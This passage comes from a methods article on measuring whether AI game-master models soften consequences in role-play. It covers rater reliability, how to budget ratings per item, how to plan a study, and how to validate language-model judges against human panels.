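Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that they would have needed 27 raters to reach a reliability of 0.80, and that with three raters no number of sentences would have been enough. The figure of 27 is probably too low, because the calculation seems to have used the raw variance of the models' averages, which includes the raters' disagreement. Those averages differed by less than the raters' conflicting preferences alone would be expected to produce, so the standard estimate of the real variance between models is negative. The data are therefore consistent with no real difference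 between the models, in which case no panel could rank them.

### Conflicting advice on ratings per item

Researchers disagree about whether to use a fixed number of ratings to cover more items or to collect more ratings per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings based on five sets of human judgements about topics such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. They simulated one model that answered as people did and another that was slightly worse, then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably tell the two apart.

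In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) found that the best number of raters per item depended on how they scored the models. On one set of offensiveness judgements, checking whether a model matched the majority answer took 2,500 ratings and worked best with two per item. Checking whether it reproduced the full split of opinion among raters took only 1,000 ratings and worked best with 140 per item. Every data set had at least one measure that needed no more than 1,000 ratings, usually with more than ten per item. They conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that as many as 100 responses per item can be a good use of a fixed budget.

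*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) gives the opposite advice. Rating a set of documents once each produced more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice each. The study had only three ratings per item, too few to test the large panels that did well in the simulations.

These results can all be right because they concern different goals. Someone who wants to know what share of players would accept a particular death needs many verdicts on that death. To estimate a model's average, it is usually better to spread the verdicts over more scenarios, provided that enough different people give them. Raters also tend to agree best on averages, as Zhang and colleagues found for role-play models.

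*Forest vs Tree* treats every rating as if it came from a new person, but Carla is equally strict about every outcome she judges. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by resampling real ratings in two ways. One drew ratings separately for each item, which ignores raters' habits, and the other kept each rater's answers together across items. The paper could compare the two methods on two data sets. For a measure based on the split of opinion, the smallest sufficient budgets and the best number of raters per item were as follows.

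| Data set | Ignoring raters' habits | Allowing for them |
|---|---|---|
| DICES: 350 chatbot conversations, all judged for safety by the same 123 people | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Toxicity: 107,620 comments, in batches of 20 judged by the same people | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |

A third data set, D3code, contains 4,554 items that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. Pandita and colleagues analysed it only by drawing ratings separately for each item, so their analysis doesn't show the effect of raters' habits.

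The rise from 40 to 100 shows the direction of the effect better than its size, because 100 was the largest number tested and the numbers above 20 went up in steps of 20. The best number per item also didn't rise when the researchers scored models against the majority answer. It stayed at 40 for DICES and at one for Toxicity, although the budget for Toxicity rose from 500 ratings to 2,500.

A role-play study shouldn't copy the split of 1,000 ratings into ten items with 100 raters each. In these simulations, the worse model had 30% of its answers changed at random, so its flaw was spread over all the items and a few of them were enough to reveal it. A real model might let characters lose money or friends but not die, and ten scenarios could easily miss that.

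### Planning the study

1. **Run a pilot.** Sadab and Sakhawat recommend a small one in which every rater judges everything. Ten raters and 20 scenarios, with a model's outcome and a reference outcome for each, would take 400 verdicts.

2. **Estimate the components.** For one source, start with the variance of the 20 scenario averages and subtract the part due to noise, which is the remaining variance divided by the number of raters. If the scenario averages have a variance of 0.185 and the remaining variance is 0.35, the scenario component is 0.185 − 0.35 ÷ 10 = 0.15. The rater component works the same way, using the raters' averages and dividing by the number of scenarios. If an estimate comes out negative, the usual practice is to report it as zero.

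For a comparison, a *mixed model* can estimate the gap between sources and the variation across raters and scenarios together. In the R package *lme4*, the formula, extended from an example by Judd and colleagues, is `verdict ~ source + (source | rater) + (source | scenario)`, with one row of data per verdict. Coding the sources as −0.5 and +0.5 makes the source effect equal to the gap. This model treats the three verdicts as evenly spaced numbers, so a model for ordered answers is a useful check on the result.

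Pilot estimates are rough. If ten raters give an estimated rater variance of 0.10, the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.37, so it is safer to plan for a value well above the estimate.

3. **Choose the numbers.** The researcher first decides on the smallest gap that would matter. A gap of 0.20 could mean that 20 more outcomes in every 100 are too soft instead of correct. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the standard error should be no more than the gap divided by 2.8, or about 0.07. With the more favourable inputs from the comparison above, 80 scenarios and 12 raters would achieve that, at 160 verdicts per rater.

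Rules of thumb from other fields are a poor substitute for this calculation. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 items, but their advice is for experiments on reaction times.

4. **Fix the analysis in advance.** Before collecting the main verdicts, the researcher should write down the claim, the population of raters it covers, the coding, the statistical model, the treatment of "cannot tell" and the grounds for excluding a rater. The plan should also say when to stop. Someone who keeps recruiting raters until the model looks significantly soft will eventually find softness in a model that has none. If the pilot leads to changes in the question or the scenarios, its verdicts shouldn't count towards the final result.

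## Using a language model as the judge

A comparison with 80 scenarios and 12 raters takes 1,920 verdicts, and each additional model takes another 960. A model judge can produce these quickly and cheaply, so large studies often use one in place of most of their raters. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, adds that model judges are appealing for stories because they don't need a correct answer for comparison.

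The researcher still has to show that the judge's verdicts are good, and can only do that by comparing them with people's verdicts. If Carla calls the broken leg too soft and Dev calls it too harsh, the judge's verdict can't match both. Human disagreement therefore limits how well anyone can check the judge.

### What agreement with raters can show

A judge model can match the average human rating more closely than individual raters match one another, because averaging cancels out some of the raters' odd reactions. Its practical ceiling on subjective questions is therefore higher than the level of human agreement. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) sets the ceiling at that level, arguing that a judge can't be expected to agree with raters more than they agree with each other.

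For example, suppose any two raters' severity scores correlate at 0.30 and their odd reactions are independent.

| Compared with the panel | Correlation with one rater | Correlation with the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| A judge that always gives the average view of all such raters | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| A much weaker judge | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Even the ideal judge scores only 0.75 against a panel of three. The weaker judge scores 0.30. A study could report that this equals the agreement between people, but another human rater would score 0.41 against the same panel.

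*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. On 200 retold stories, a Gemini judge's scores correlated at 0.44 with the median of three raters, while an average rater's correlated at 0.40 with the median of the other two. An average rater would probably also have reached about 0.44 if compared with the median of three others, so the judge agreed with the raters about as well as another rater would. In the task about predicted endings, Sui and colleagues compared the judge with one expert at a time, and its average kappa was 0.26, compared with about 0.40 between experts.

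Formal tests can also check whether a judge can replace a rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the judge with each rater in turn and accepts the judge if it does better than at least half of them. This requires every rater to label the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement by repeatedly drawing a few human answers per item, swapping one for the judge's, and checking that agreement among the answers doesn't meaningfully fall. About 100 items are often enough.

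### Disputed and undisputed items

A single agreement figure can hide a judge's mistakes if many of the items are disputed. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond correlation* that if two people disagree about an item, a third label chosen at random can't agree with them any less than they agree with each other.

One study tested a Claude judge on sentence pairs where five people had each said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Overall, alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the judge and the majority. But on the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed, the judge gave a different answer about 11% of the time. On the most disputed 16%, alpha was 0.04 among the people and 0.37 between the judge and the majority, which makes the judge look better than the people. Sorting the pairs by agreement guarantees that alpha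 among the people will be very high on the unanimous pairs and very low on the disputed ones, so the judge's error rate on the unanimous pairs is the most informative result.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, found a similar pattern in conversation. Their data set, UPHELD, contains practical dialogues written by professional scriptwriters, such as a customer trying to fix a printer. Models wrote alternative next lines, and five people compared each with the scriptwriter's line. Average kappa was 0.33. The table shows how often two versions of a judge matched the people's most common answer.

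| Raters who gave the most common answer | Yes-or-no judge | Five-point judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 76% | 34% |
| Three or four of five | 80% | 38% |
| All five | 93% | 63% |

The judge did better when people agreed more, but the five-point version still failed to match more than a third of the unanimous human answers, which human disagreement can't explain. The unanimous cases may also have been unusually easy, because people agreed most about planted replies that were either random lines or close paraphrases of the scriptwriter's line. A role-play study that planted absurdly soft outcomes could likewise get a high overall figure because those outcomes were easy to judge.

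### What a character did and what the character should have done

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed check of a judge in role-play. They stopped 40 stories partway through, gave the main characters to one of six models, and let each story continue. A DeepSeek judge then placed 3,846 consequential choices on a five-step scale: giving way, holding back, pressing on, openly opposing someone, and crossing a line through force, threats or deception. It also judged which step the character should have taken, given their profile.

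When a profile called for crossing a line, the character did something milder 20% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models set a cautious limit on what characters do. That is plausible, but crossing a line is the top step of the scale, so any departure from it has to be milder, and characters departed from the bottom step even more often, 33% of the time. The acting instructions also permitted caution and waiting, and prohibited adding drama for its own sake. The result is not direct evidence that models soften consequences, because the scale measures what characters do, and a separate model, the same one throughout, determined what happened to them as a result.

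The three authors checked the judge by making the same judgements themselves, without seeing its answers. These are some of the results, measured as chance-corrected agreement.

| Judgement | Items | Among the three people | Judge and the people's majority or median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, intensity, tension and warmth of the story | 600 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| How high the stakes of a choice were | 300 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
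| Which step the action was on | 300 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Which step the profile called for | 300 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| How the story ended | 57 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

For each of the eight judgements used in their results, Zhang and colleagues required the judge to agree with the majority at least as well as the people agreed with each other. The judge met this standard on all eight, but the earlier example shows that a judge worse than an ordinary rater can also meet it.

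The two rows where people's agreement was 0.51 are the most useful for a study of softening. If the annotators' mistakes were independent, a fourth person would have agreed with the majority at roughly 0.65 on both. The judge did better than that at labelling what the character did, and worse at deciding what the profile called for. The second task is closer to judging whether an outcome is appropriate, because it requires a standard for what should happen. One comparison can't establish a general rule, but a judge that grades severity well may still misjudge which severity fits.

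### Players' experience and the quality of a story

A judge may not be able to tell from a transcript how the story felt to play. In *NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), nine models each ran interactive stories for eight simulated users, and three model judges scored the 72 episodes on 11 qualities. Separately, 12 people played stories based on their own experiences and gave 80 sets of ratings.

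People and model judges both ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and Claude Opus 4.6 second overall, but they disagreed about the models in the middle. Their scores differed most on the player's experience, especially whether someone would want to play again, where people gave higher scores. They differed less on relevance and coherence.

The people and the model judges rated different episodes, which may explain some of the difference in their ratings. People may also rate a story more generously when it is about their own life and they have just spent 20 minutes playing it. A study would need players, outside readers and model judges to rate the same sessions to separate these explanations. Until then, a model judge is a doubtful substitute for asking players whether they got the risk they wanted.

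Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human and model ratings of the same 200 stories, 100 by people and 100 by five models. The 115 human readers gave 441 sets of ratings on 11 qualities, and the model judge, Llama 3.3, rated every story.

On the human-written stories, the judge's rank correlation with readers was highest for elaboration, at 0.31. It was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise, and for four of the 11 qualities it was too weak to rule out chance. Each story had only about 2.2 readers on average, which would lower the correlations even for a good judge. If one reader's reliability was 0.30, an ideal judge would have reached a correlation of only about 0.5. The small number of readers could therefore explain part of the weak result for creativity, but not the near-zero correlation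 for surprise.

Model judges, like people, are generally more reliable on averages than on single replies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that human and judge ratings of single replies correlated at only 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait, but agreed much better once the replies from each model were averaged. A judge may therefore rank game-master models well while being unreliable about the severity of any single outcome, but averaging won't correct a threshold that is too strict or too lenient.

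### When the judge shares the model's leniency

If similar training leads one model to spare the investigator and the model judging it to rate bruises as the "correct" outcome, the judge will miss the softening it is supposed to measure. Nobody appears to have tested this for role-play outcomes, but research on factual questions shows how it could happen. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. They especially overrated models from the same company or family as the judge.

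A judge could have this problem and still agree closely with people. In the earlier example of ten outcomes with severities from 1 to 7, a judge with a threshold of 3 would call three of them too soft, and so would three raters with the same threshold. Kappa would be 1, and the judge would pass any test of whether it could replace one of these raters. But a panel with thresholds of 6 would call eight of the ten too soft.

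Small panels make this more likely. If half of all players were as gentle as Dev, a random panel of three would contain only gentle players one time in eight. The risk could be higher for three colleagues or members of one gaming group, since they aren't chosen at random.

Comparing the model's outcomes with those of human game masters helps if the judge is equally lenient towards both, but it may not be. Tutone and colleagues' judge gave every AI-written story full marks for six of the 11 qualities, including creativity. On novelty, it scored the AI stories 0.70 points higher than the human ones, while readers scored them only 0.15 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A role-play judge with the same preference might rate a mild outcome, such as bruises, as acceptable when the model wrote it but too soft when a game master did.

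Language model judges also differ in strictness. In Huang and colleagues' study, three judges scored the same episodes, and their averages were 1.97, 3.22 and 3.58 out of 5. A judge's reputation for strictness is a poor guide, since *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another. The researcher has to measure leniency directly on the role-play outcomes.

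Adding more judges may not help much. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), majority voting did not reliably improve accuracy because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 within panels of Qwen3 judges and at 0.66 to 0.71 within MiniMax panels. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either. Choosing a judge from a different family than the game master is still sensible, but that alone doesn't show that the judge is impartial.

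### Checks to run before trusting a judge

No study appears to have tested any of the checks proposed below on a judge of role-play outcomes, although two have been tried in other settings.

**A researcher can test the judge with outcomes whose order of severity is known.** The researcher writes several endings to the same jump, such as a lost hat, bruises, a broken leg, a lost leg and death, and has people confirm the order. The judge sees each ending separately, mixed in with other outcomes. Its severity scores should follow the order, and its verdicts should never move back towards "too soft" as the injuries get worse. The verdicts also show how severe an ending must be before the judge stops calling it too soft, and the researcher can compare that threshold with each rater's. Subasic and colleagues used planted replies to check their human raters, who scored paraphrases highest and random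 lines lowest.

To test whether the judge takes genre into account, researchers can have it rate the same passage twice, once labelled grim horror and once labelled light adventure. If the character is only bruised, the judge should be more likely to rate the outcome as too soft under the horror label. If the label makes no difference, the judge may be grading severity or prose quality and ignoring the genre. The passage has to be plain enough to suit both labels. Human raters should do the same task, since their ratings may not change much either. Researchers can test whether the judge takes the player's preference into account in the same way, by changing "my character can die" to "I'd like to keep this character".

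Researchers should report a judge's results on disputed and undisputed outcomes separately, as Elangovan and colleagues did for sentence pairs and summaries. In role-play, the undisputed outcomes can be clear cases that a separate panel picks in advance. These should include some outcomes that are clearly correct and some that are clearly too harsh. If all of them were clearly too soft, a judge that calls everything in horror too soft would look excellent. Mistakes on undisputed outcomes count against the judge, while on disputed ones the researcher should check which raters' ratings it matches.

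**A study should compare the judge's rate of "too soft" with each rater's.** Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison. Across 185 choices, people found that the action fitted the character's profile 72% of the time, and the judge found this 70% of the time. But similar overall rates can hide favouritism towards one source, so a study should report the rates separately for each rater and each source. This table adds an invented judge to the rates used earlier to illustrate the Rasch model.

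| | Model's outcomes called too soft | Game masters' outcomes called too soft |
|---|---|---|
| Dev | 12% | 3% |
| Ana | 47% | 21% |
| Carla | 81% | 60% |
| Judge | 20% | 22% |

Both of the judge's rates fall between Dev's and Carla's, so its overall strictness looks normal. But unlike all three people, the judge doesn't find the model softer than the game masters. Comparing the judge with people would miss this problem if every rater shared the judge's preference, so the panel should include strict players and people who have run horror games for strangers as well as friends.
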